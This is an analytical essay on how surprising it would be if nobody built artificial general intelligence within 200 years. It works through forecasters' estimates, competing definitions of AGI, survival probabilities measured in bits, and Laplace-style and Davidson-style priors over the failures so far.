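# How hard is artificial general intelligence to build? Setting a prior, and judging how surprising 200 more years would be

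## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a capable human, though definitions differ in detail. Researchers have pursued it under various names since the 1950s, and people have been predicting its arrival for about as long. Some forecasters expect AGI within a couple of years, a few people think it already exists, and a few specialists have named years around two centuries away.

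How surprised should someone in December 2026 be to learn that nobody will build AGI in the next 200 years? The answer depends on how hard that person thinks AGI is to build. Someone who thinks present methods need only more computing power should be astonished, while someone who thinks several deep ideas about intelligence are still missing might be only mildly surprised. Stating a degree of surprise therefore commits a person to a view of the difficulty. Anyone who calls 200 more years absurd has to defend a very small probability that AGI will take that long, and anyone who calls it normal has to defend a large one.

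### Where figures of 200 years come from

The economist Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. After returning to an AI conference in 2012, he estimated in *AI Progress Estimate* that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities in the previous 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years at that rate, which is 200 years at 10% and 400 years at 5%. Hanson put it more loosely, saying that at current rates there was at least a century to go, and perhaps a great many.

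Until 2017 he asked researchers he met the same question, and had them judge their subfield as people had understood it 20 years earlier so that nobody could redefine it to fit its successes. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20% for language processing. Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping, while Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level two decades earlier.

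Hanson's sample is small and made up of people he happened to run into, but the main weakness is in the method's assumptions. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, from AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, says the method assumes that AI keeps progressing at the average rate observed so far and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. A constant rate is doubtful when progress depends on growing inputs. Money growing at 10% a year needs only 24 years to go from a tenth of a target to the whole of it, however long the first tenth took. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold over the 20 years in question, so three more centuries at "current rates" would mean fifteen more thousandfold increases. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* adds that researchers may not think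 of steady exponential growth as acceleration, in which case their answers to Hanson's two questions are inconsistent.

All four respondents who reported acceleration answered in May 2014 or later, a sign that the pace may have changed while the replies were being collected. One of them, Henry Kautz, said in 2016 that language processing had come 10% of the way in 20 years, though progress had been faster in the last five. At that average rate, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years. Seven years later, large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text from vast amounts of it, were conversing fluently with the general public. So although the replies are decent evidence of how far researchers felt they had come, they are poor evidence of when the goal would be reached.

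Hanson has other arguments besides the division. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he gave a median date of roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty, and was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years. According to AI Impacts' summary of his reasoning, the current boom looks to him like earlier booms, and nobody has a good sense of how much research remains. So unless progress comes in large lumps, there is little reason to think the field is five years from the goal rather than, say, halfway there.

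Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum, reached a similarly distant date in a different way. For *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) asked 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Of the 18 who answered, Brooks gave the latest year, 2200, which he called just a guess. A year later, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, he described himself as an outlier and wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks.

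In the interview with Ford, Brooks argued that biological intelligence relies on hundreds of algorithms, that AI will need hundreds more than it has, and that nobody can predict when any one of them will start to work. Backpropagation, the procedure by which neural networks learn from their errors, took about 30 years of work to succeed on a large scale. In the 2019 essay, Brooks also argued that AGI must be at least 30 to 50 years away, because an AGI ought to be able to drive as a person does, and Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to take that long to spread. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but 30 to 50 years is far short of 200. Urmson was also talking about cars being "slowly integrated" onto the roads, which depends on factories and regulators as well as on machine intelligence.

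Brooks has kept publishing dated predictions without softening his position. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that his 2018 forecasts had held up well and had been, if anything, a little too optimistic. The Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026) quoted his view that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog is "so much harder than most people imagine it to be". In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks still predicted that such a robot would arrive no earlier than 2048, and that a robot with a six-year-old's understanding of people would arrive no earlier than 2050. These dates are lower bounds, so a person could accept all of them and still expect AGI in 2060.

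### Measuring surprise

A *prior* is the set of probabilities a person holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. Someone who knows nothing about AI except that people have tried and failed to build AGI for seventy years might give it a 1% chance of arriving in the coming year. That 1% is a prior with respect to everything that has happened inside the laboratories. Even a prior based on very little knowledge can be unreasonable. In *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), Tobias Baumann objected to people who gave AGI a 10% chance within ten years merely because they had no idea. By the same reasoning, they would have to give 10% each to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and the collapse of the financial system. With thirty independent events of that kind, the chance of at least one in the decade would be 96%, which does not match the record of past decades.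 Baumann's own estimate for AGI was 1–2% at most.

The *hazard rate* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived before. The *survival probability* is the chance that it has still not arrived after a given number of years, and it comes from multiplying together the chances of getting through each year:

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *hₙ*)

where *hₖ* is the hazard in year *k*. Take a hazard of 2% every year. The chance of no AGI after ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, about 82%. After 200 years it is 1.8%. A small annual chance, left alone for long enough, does a great deal of work.

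*Surprise in bits* is minus the base-2 logarithm of an outcome's probability. Each bit is as surprising as one more coin toss landing heads, so three heads in a row, with a probability of one in eight, carry three bits. An outcome with a probability of 10% carries 3.3 bits, one with 1% carries 6.6, and one with 0.1% carries 10. The 1.8% above comes to 5.8 bits, slightly less than six heads in a row. The scale is useful because people tend to treat 1% and 0.1% alike as "unlikely", although the second is a tenth as probable.

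When the hazard is constant, each stretch of time equal to the median wait adds exactly one bit. The table applies this to a few medians, counting from 2026. Neither Hanson nor Brooks proposed a constant hazard; it is a simple way to turn a single date into a full distribution.

| Median date | Median wait | Hazard per year | Chance of no AGI by 2226 | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2046, for illustration | 20 years | 3.4% | 0.1% | 10 bits |
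| 2076, for illustration | 50 years | 1.4% | 6% | 4 bits |
| Hanson's 2150 | 124 years | 0.6% | 33% | 1.6 bits |
| Brooks's 2200 | 174 years | 0.4% | 45% | 1.1 bits |

For anyone who shares Brooks's median, then, two more centuries without AGI would be about as remarkable as a coin landing heads.

The median alone doesn't settle the matter, although the table might suggest that it does. It fixes only the date by which half the probability has been used up, and the other half can lie anywhere beyond. Suppose two forecasters both name 2046 as their median. Anna assumes a constant hazard and gives a 0.1% probability to reaching 2226 without AGI. Ben sets aside 10% for the possibility that intelligence depends on something nobody will work out for centuries. His probability of reaching 2226 without AGI is therefore slightly over 10%, a hundred times Anna's, and that outcome would carry 3.3 bits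 of surprise for him instead of 10. In a survey that asks for the 50% year, as Ford's did, their answers would be identical. A forecaster therefore has to argue separately for the *tail*, the part of the distribution beyond some late date.

### Difficulty and duration

How long AGI takes depends on its difficulty, meaning how much work it needs, and on how fast people and machines do that work. Hanson's extrapolation doesn't separate the two, because it holds the pace fixed. Suppose that 400 years of work remained at the pace of 2012. If the pace doubles every 20 years, the same work takes 78 years, even though AGI is just as difficult.

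Brooks doubts that the pace of technological development changes much. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes far longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. By his count, neural networks spent about sixty years in research. He allows that bursts of rapid improvement occur, but says they refine essentially one idea. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, he answered that everyone in his historical examples had thought their own time was different.

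The best evidence against him on this point is a rough measurement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic now makes AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. In 2018 Baumann thought it implausible that AI would vastly accelerate progress before it was highly intelligent. A doubling is not vast, but it would cut 200 years of work to 100 even if the rate never rose again. The estimate may not apply to the discovery of new principles, which is the kind of work Brooks has in mind, because a company can do its engineering faster without reaching new insights any sooner.

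A ban, a major war or a collapse in funding could delay AGI for a long time even if it were easy to build, so a wait of 200 years would not by itself prove that the problem was hard. A prior over dates has to account for both how much work AGI takes and how fast people do it, and a person can be badly wrong about either.

### AI in December 2026

METR estimates that AI already speeds up AI research. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Nearly everyone had expected slower progress, except the heads of AI companies, who had mostly expected slightly faster progress. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI ones. Whether AGI is near, or already here, depends partly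 on the definition. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA said it had been achieved, on a modest definition, while Greg Brockman of OpenAI thought the field was 70–80% of the way there and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the framing. Physical skill lags well behind, and Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in real use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

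A reader can estimate how surprised to be by taking the following steps in order, replacing any figure with one they find more credible.

1. Fix the event: what counts as AGI, and what counts as delay.
2. Start from ignorance, with a probability based on the effort that has so far failed to produce it.
3. Use evolution and the brain to put bounds on the difficulty.
4. Weigh rival models of intelligence, which disagree about how much is still missing.
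5. Turn the missing ideas into a distribution of dates.
6. Update that distribution on the evidence of recent years.
7. Check the result against surveys and the record of past forecasts.
8. Read off the probability that lies beyond 200 years, and convert it into bits.

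## Fixing what counts as AGI and what counts as delay

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, who has elsewhere estimated that the field is 70–80% of the way to AGI, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. A month later Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was still predicting AGI for 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). All three knew much the same systems, so they disagree at least partly about what "AGI" means.

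People can mean very different things by "AGI". In Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because people could ask them to attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even if they did the tasks badly. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field of AGI research, holds that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person does. Another 200 years without AGI is already impossible by Agüera y Arcas's definition, but by Bach's standard AGI could still be missing long after machines had taken over most office work.

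A question about AGI is usable if a stranger could settle it on the closing date. The stranger would have to know which tasks count, how skilled a human the machine must match, how much it may cost, whether an unreleased system qualifies, and who decides.

### Four definitions compared

Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* defines AGI in order to set a prior for the research funder Open Philanthropy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the wording put to LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts and successful forecasters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) plans Google DeepMind's safety research around a level of ability called "Exceptional AGI". Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI by how it affects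 the world.

| Definition | Tasks | Standard to reach | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Virtually any cognitive task | As good as any human | What the human would cost |
| LEAP, 2026 | 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times the human cost |
| Exceptional AGI | A wide range of non-physical tasks | 99th percentile of skilled adults | None |
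| Benson-Tilsen | Working out how to work things out, and building powerful things with the results | Very large effects on the world, reached as humanity reaches them | None |

To satisfy Davidson's definition, a program would have to do nearly any mental work an employer could give it, including work that lasts for months, as well as the best person and for the same money. Long, messy jobs are the most likely to remain beyond AI. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, explains that developers train models most effectively where a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics. A computer can't check a company's strategy that way, and the strategy's effects may take years to show. On a test called AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, the best model of July 2026 completed everything required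 in only about 3% of tasks. An AI-managed café in Stockholm served coffee but spent $16,000 of its $18,000 within two months, though most new cafés run by people also fail. Wiblin knows of no measurement that shows whether the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work is closing.

People could also disagree about whether Davidson's definition has been met because they interpret "cognitive" differently. When Elon Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still could not drive themselves everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reports the reply that the teenager has had 17 years of training. Anyone who counts driving as cognitive, as Brooks in effect does, may have to wait decades longer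 for the definition to be met than someone who counts it as physical. Huang and Brockman come closest to saying that something like Davidson's threshold has been reached, but they don't state a definition, so their remarks can't settle whether it has.

The LEAP wording removes the dispute over driving by leaving out physical tasks. It also fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise as people become more productive with AI's help. However, the system must be commercially available, so a government could postpone AGI under this wording just by keeping a finished system off the market. The more generous cost limit matters to someone choosing between 2030 and 2035, but hardly at all over two centuries. Wiblin puts the average fall in the price of computation over the past decade at about 30% a year. At that rate, a system five times as expensive as a person would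 cost the same as a person after four and a half years.

In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel's median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Some results make the LEAP threshold look closer than that. In GDPval, a set of work tasks that OpenAI drew from 44 professions, graders choose between a model's answer and a professional's. By mid-2026, they chose the professional's over Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But the graders were AI models, and each task was a self-contained exercise with clear instructions, unlike much of a real job.

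Exceptional AGI is the easiest of the four to declare achieved, because nobody has said how wide a "wide range" is. A reader impressed by AI's mathematics, programming and short professional tasks could say it has already arrived. Another could say it hasn't, because AI still lacks the continuous learning from experience, reliable memory and consistency that Hassabis lists as missing. Both could hold their positions for decades without contradicting the definition. Shah and colleagues thought in 2025 that such systems might plausibly exist by 2030. According to Inc. Russia, Shane Legg, one of Shah's co-authors, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026, so he evidently doesn't think it has arrived.

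Benson-Tilsen defines AGI by how a system gets its results. An AI that found a way to manufacture things with atomic precision merely by searching through arrangements of atoms could transform the world, but he wouldn't call it AGI. In a 2025 exchange with the researcher Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he says the relevant ability is gaining ideas for oneself instead of copying them. He argues that children mostly form the concept of a chair on their own and then attach the word to it. Independently reinventing an existing idea also counts. Demski accepts that models at the time did poorly on novel tasks and needed far more data than people, but he doubts that these limits are fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, researchers trained models on about as much language as a person learns from, and the models reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

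The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the best test so far of whether AI has this ability. Levent Alpöge describes the division of labour in a letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous case. Claude then made tens of suggestions that left him in awe, including the length of a chain of constructions central to the argument. That looks like more than copying, but VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), surveying that month's results, found that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Musk's announcement implies that AI has passed Benson-Tilsen's threshold, while Ben Goertzel, another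 founder of AGI research, told Musser that Astra still lacks a creative spark. An observer can't easily tell a reinvented idea from a remembered one, so this definition could stay in dispute for decades even if machines had long since met it.

### The last few per cent

If a definition of AGI requires machines to master every task, AGI arrives only when they master the last one. Suppose machines master 99 tasks out of 100 by 2035 and the last in 2235. Someone who predicted 200 more years without AGI would be right, even though machines had been doing nearly all mental work since 2035.

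If a definition of AGI requires every task on a long list, AI is likely to fall short on at least one, even when each looks easy. Suppose the list has 1,000 tasks and AI has an independent 99.9% chance of mastering each within 30 years. The chance that it masters all of them is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or 37%, so the definition probably wouldn't be met. If the definition required only 90% of the tasks, success would be practically certain. Real tasks aren't independent, since a system that learned as flexibly as a person would pick up many of them at once. The more the tasks are mastered together, the less likely it is that only a few remain.

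Current systems' failures are concentrated in particular tasks. According to a rule of thumb from METR that Wiblin reports, a model that succeeds half the time across a set of tasks always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts would help only with the middle group. The tasks in the last group change as models improve, though, so the pattern is evidence that abilities are uneven, not that any particular task will remain unsolved for a century.

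The LEAP wording allows failure on a tenth of the tasks but requires success in *every* non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus similarly defines AGI by four conditions, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes, and the last one to be met sets the date. People also reserve some work for one another. If the law requires a human judge, for example, the absence of machine judges is not evidence of what machines can do. A definition should therefore be based on what a system can do, not on what people employ it for.

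Loosening the definition has its own drawback. OpenAI's charter, which METR quotes in a review of definitions, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition and still be unable to do nearly half of economically valuable work, possibly including the discovery of new ideas. It is better to decide in advance which tasks are so important that a system that fails at any one of them shouldn't count as AGI.

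### Undisturbed research and the world as it is

"When will AGI arrive?" is ambiguous. A *conditional* forecast assumes that research continues undisturbed, while an *all-things-considered* forecast also accounts for the chance that bans, wars or collapse will interrupt it.

Benson-Tilsen gives AGI a long tail for reasons of both kinds: it may be extremely hard to make, civilisation may collapse, and there is a sliver of a chance that people will agree not to make it for a long time. He is uneasy about giving a single probability because it mixes matters he has thought through with social ones he can't predict, such as how many people will be doing original research in 15 years. The two can be kept apart with one line of arithmetic:

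*P*(no AGI) = *P*(undisturbed) × *P*(no AGI if undisturbed) + *P*(disturbed) × *P*(no AGI if disturbed)

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that research has a 90% chance of staying undisturbed for 200 years, and that the chance of no AGI is 2% if it stays undisturbed and 50% if it is disturbed. The overall chance of no AGI is then 1.8% + 5%, or 6.8%. That outcome would be a surprise of 5.6 bits given undisturbed research and 3.9 bits overall. Nearly three quarters of the 6.8% comes from cases where research is disturbed, so a person who shared these numbers and woke in 2226 to find no AGI should suspect a ban or a catastrophe before concluding that intelligence was too hard to build.

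Published forecasts often leave the condition unclear. Davidson calls some of his final figures "all-things-considered", meaning that they average several ways of modelling research and give some weight to AGI being impossible. LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, not on research continuing undisturbed. The panel puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so the unconditional chance is about 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% around 2057.

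Whether a fall in funding counts as a disturbance to research depends on why investors leave. It does if a war has ruined them. But if they leave because the machines have stopped improving, as happened in earlier slumps known as AI winters, the delay results from the difficulty of building AGI, and excluding it would make AGI look easier than it is.

### A question that can be settled

The following question applies these lessons. Its thresholds are choices, and a reader can change them.

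> By the end of 2226, will there have been an AI system able to do at least 95% of the non-physical work people were paid for in 2025, including original research, as well as a capable professional of that year could and for no more than five times the cost?

- The system may combine several models with ordinary software, as long as a user can give any of the tasks to the same system. Its makers may equip it as they like. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar puzzles with standard software around it, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. An unreleased system counts if outsiders can test it.
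- The 95% refers to hours of work, including projects that last for months. The remaining 5% can't include original research, for which the system must find its own strategy as well as carry it out.
- Fifteen specialists with no stake in an AI company vote on whether a system qualifies, and eight votes settle the matter. Forecasters give the probability of that majority. An earlier LEAP question asked instead what *share* of panelists would choose "rapid" progress, and, as *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* argues, both the respondents and the people who wrote up the results confused that share with the probability of rapid progress. If everyone foresaw a vote of 30% to 70%, the expected share would be 30% and the probability of a majority close to zero.
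- Research counts as undisturbed unless bans, wars or a general collapse hold it below half its 2026 level for more than ten years in total. If they do, the conditional forecast is void, like a bet that has been called off, while the all-things-considered forecast still stands. A loss of funding caused by disappointing results voids neither.

From here on, "AGI" means a system that would win that vote, and "200 more years" means that none has done so by the end of 2226. Probabilities assume undisturbed research unless described as "all things considered".

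## A starting probability from the failures so far

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson considers someone who withdrew from the world in 1956, the year the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field, and who has since received a message every December saying that nobody has built AGI yet. By December 2026, this person will have received 70 messages. Davidson asks what they should believe about the years ahead. The answer separates what the long record of failure implies from what people know about the machines themselves.

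### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace similarly asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and assumed at the outset that *p* was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

For AGI, each year is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. If the annual chance of success is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging over all the values *p* might have gives

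∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

The chance of *m* further failures after *n* failures is the chance of *n* + *m* in a row divided by the chance of *n* in a row:

*P*(no AGI for *m* more years) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1 + *m*)

With *n* = 70, the chance of failure next year is 71/72, so the hazard is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of no AGI in the next 200 years is 71/271, about 26%, or 1.9 bits of surprise.

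If the annual chance of success stayed at 1.4%, the chance of 200 more years without artificial general intelligence would be only 6%. Laplace's rule gives four times that, because it treats each further failure as evidence that the task is harder than it seemed. Under the rule, the annual chance falls to 1/73 after one more year of failure and to 1/172 after a century.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same result without any trials. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in the Wall's life. That gave a 50% chance that the Wall would stand for between a third of its age and three times its age longer, or about 3 to 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Suppose that December 2026 is likewise a random moment in the wait from 1956 to AGI. If AGI is at least 200 more years away, the wait lasts at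 least 270 years, and the present falls within the first 70/270 of it. The chance of that is also 26%.

The two results agree because Laplace's rule approaches Gott's 70/270 as the trials get shorter. If the trials are months instead of years, the formula gives 841/3,241, or 25.9%.

However, Gott's argument depends on whether we draw at random from moments or from people. Many more people wonder about AGI now than did in 1960. Suppose their number doubles every ten years until AGI arrives. Then half of all the people who ever wonder about it do so in the last decade of the wait, and a randomly chosen one of them should expect AGI within about ten years. Such growth couldn't continue for two centuries, since 20 doublings would turn 200,000 people into 200 billion. But we can't tell from the elapsed time alone which kind of draw to use.

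### Why no prior is neutral

Giving every future year the same probability of AGI is impossible if time has no end. Probabilities must add up to one, but the total over infinitely many years would be infinite if each year had the same positive probability, and zero if each year had zero. A person could set a deadline and divide the probability equally among the years before it, but the deadline would then determine the answer. Dividing it equally over the next 1,000 years gives an 80% chance of no AGI for 200 years, while dividing it over the next 400 gives a 50% chance.

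Laplace avoided the difficulty by spreading belief evenly over the annual chance of success instead of over the years, but that is also a choice. Another prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on chances close to 0 and close to 1, on the view that many things are either nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. A third, the Haldane prior, sets the chance of success equal to the success rate so far, which is zero. Statisticians describe all three as "uninformative", yet after 70 failures the chance of no AGI in the next 200 years is 26% with Laplace's prior, 51% with Jeffreys's and 100% with Haldane's.

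Laplace's rule also gives absurd probabilities for the past. It implies that the people leaving Dartmouth in 1956 should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If each trial lasts a month, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, and if each lasts two years it falls to 83%, although nothing about the world has changed. After 70 years of failure the length of a trial hardly matters, but the excessive optimism at the start still makes the rule's later estimates too high. Davidson compares using the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. Anyone who knows how long buildings usually last would guess much longer, and the recluse similarly knows that very ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year.

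### Davidson's model

In 2021 Davidson kept Laplace's mathematics but let the forecaster choose the starting belief. The most important choice is the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success that a sensible person would have given the first year of effort. This is written as 1/*N*, so a larger *N* means that AGI looked harder before anyone had tried. The second choice is the number of *virtual successes*, *v*, which determines how quickly failures lower the forecaster's estimate. They are called virtual because the forecaster imagines having seen them, along with (*N* − 1)*v* failures, before the real trials begin. Laplace's rule is the special case of one virtual success and one virtual failure.

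After *n* real failures, the hazard in the following year is

*h* = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

In technical terms, the belief about *p* is a beta distribution, and the resulting distribution of the waiting time is *beta-geometric*. With one virtual success it takes a simple form. Let *b* = *N* − 1 be the number of virtual failures. The chance of failing in year *j*, given failure in all the years before it, is (*b* + *j* − 1)/(*b* + *j*). When these fractions are multiplied together for successive years, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

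*P*(first success in year *k*) = *b*/[(*b* + *k* − 1)(*b* + *k*)]

*P*(no AGI for *m* more years, after *n* failures) = (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

The median wait, counted from the start, is *b* years. Davidson's central choice is a first-trial probability of 1/300, so *b* is 299 and the median as seen from 1956 is the year 2255. After 70 failures, the chance of no AGI in the next 200 years is (299 + 70)/(299 + 70 + 200), or about 65%, so that outcome would carry 0.6 bits of surprise. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance is 169/369, or 46%. These figures assume undisturbed research, because a year in which nobody does serious AI research doesn't count as a trial.

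Seventy years of failure are weak evidence that AGI is far away. Someone who started with an annual hazard of 1/300 would have given an 81% chance to failing for 70 years, so the failures only lower their hazard to about 1/370. In this model, the failures can rule out great confidence that AGI is near, but they give little support to the common argument that it must be far away because researchers have tried for so long. In 2021, Davidson concluded that the failures alone couldn't justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036. Going lower would require having thought AGI very hard before the work began, or knowing something about AI that the recluse doesn't.

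The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow. With a tenth of a virtual success, the hazard falls to 1/600, although 50 failures were hardly surprising. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, as if the forecaster had known the difficulty almost exactly from the start. Davidson finds both reactions unreasonable and prefers values between a half and one. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of 200 more years without AGI is 65% with one virtual success and 72% with half of one. With an unlimited number, failures leave the hazard unchanged and the chance is 51%.

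The forecaster also has to decide when the trials began. The 1956 Dartmouth workshop is the natural date, but someone could argue for 2000, around when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable with some estimates of the brain's, or for 5000 BC, because people have always tried to reduce their work. Under Laplace's rule, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 cuts the chance of 200 more years without AGI from 26% to 12%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance falls only from 65% to 62%. Starting in 5000 BC would raise that 65% to 97% if every ancient year counted as much as a modern one. But technology advanced far more slowly then, and when Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, all the years before 1956 count as only about 139 modern years, which makes the chance 72%.

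### Choosing the first-trial probability

The model's answer depends mostly on one number that nobody can observe. Davidson estimates it from *reference classes*, sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect, and calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

The class with the most weight is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to develop. Such fields have often succeeded within a few decades. In 1927 biologists didn't know that DNA carried genetic information, and by 1957 they understood how DNA, RNA and proteins are related. Physicists knew nothing of the strong nuclear force in 1930 and built an atomic bomb in 1945. Davidson lists 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. An optimist might therefore give AGI a 50% chance within 50 years of work, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/50.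 A more conservative forecaster might say 25% within 100 years, which gives 1/300. Davidson proposes 1/3000 as a lower limit, because it would be strange to give such a field less than a 3% chance of achieving a central aim in a century.

High-impact technologies offer two ways to set an upper limit on the annual chance of AGI. The first is to count past transformations. The Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions are arguably the only two developments that have changed work and society as much as AGI would. Two in some 10,000 years is a low average rate, but the chance should be higher now because technology advances much faster than it did for most of that period. If the chance of a transformation in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, it was between 1/130 and 1/40 in 1957, depending on how one measures progress. AGI is only one of the technologies that might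 bring such a transformation, so its own chance should be lower.

The other route is to consider what else scientists are attempting. Suppose they were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020, and a reasonable person expected less than half a success on average among them in ten years. Ten technologies over ten years make a hundred attempts, so each technology's annual chance of success can be at most about 1/200. A field that began with an annual chance of 1/100 and then failed for a century would also be at 1/200. Baumann uses the same reasoning to object to a 10% chance based on ignorance. Davidson puts little trust in the precise limit because the number of technologies and the expected number of successes are both guesses.

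Mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts followed notable conjectures that it hadn't selected for difficulty and found that an unsolved one had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. This estimate predates the recent run of conjectures solved by AI. The comparison may be apt if AGI needs one deep insight, but Davidson considers this class the least informative because proving a theorem doesn't much resemble building a mind.

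The table shows what each value implies for the next 200 years, with one virtual success and a start in 1956.

| Basis | First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by end of 2226 | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 26% | 1.9 bits |
| Ambitious technologies, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 37% | 1.4 bits |
| High-impact technologies, upper limit | 1/100 | 46% | 1.1 bits |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 54% | 0.9 bits |
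| Ambitious technologies, conservative reading | 1/300 | 65% | 0.6 bits |
| Bottom of Davidson's preferred range | 1/1000 | 84% | 0.2 bits |

Lowering the first-trial probability by a factor of 20, from 1/50 in the optimistic reading to 1/1000 at the bottom of the preferred range, only raises the chance of 200 more years without AGI from 37% to 84%. The chance of AGI in the near future is far more sensitive. In Davidson's 2021 calculation, the chance by 2036 fell from 12% to 1.5%.

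### Counting work instead of years

A calendar gives 1957, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. A second version of the model therefore counts research. It starts from an economic model in which the level of technology, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^*φ*

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and *φ* measures how much past progress helps with new progress. If *φ* is below 1, as the history of twentieth-century research suggests, integrating the equation makes *A* proportional to *R*^(1/(1 − *φ*)), where *R* is the total number of researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in *R* then improves the technology by a fixed percentage (2% if *φ* = ½), however large *R* already is. Davidson also assumes that every 1% improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so a trial is a 1% increase in all the research done to date.

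If the field is growing, counting every researcher-year as one trial would concentrate the probability in a sharp peak some decades after the start, which is a strange thing to believe about a problem of unknown difficulty. The forecaster would also be as hopeful about the next year after a million years of failure as after a thousand.

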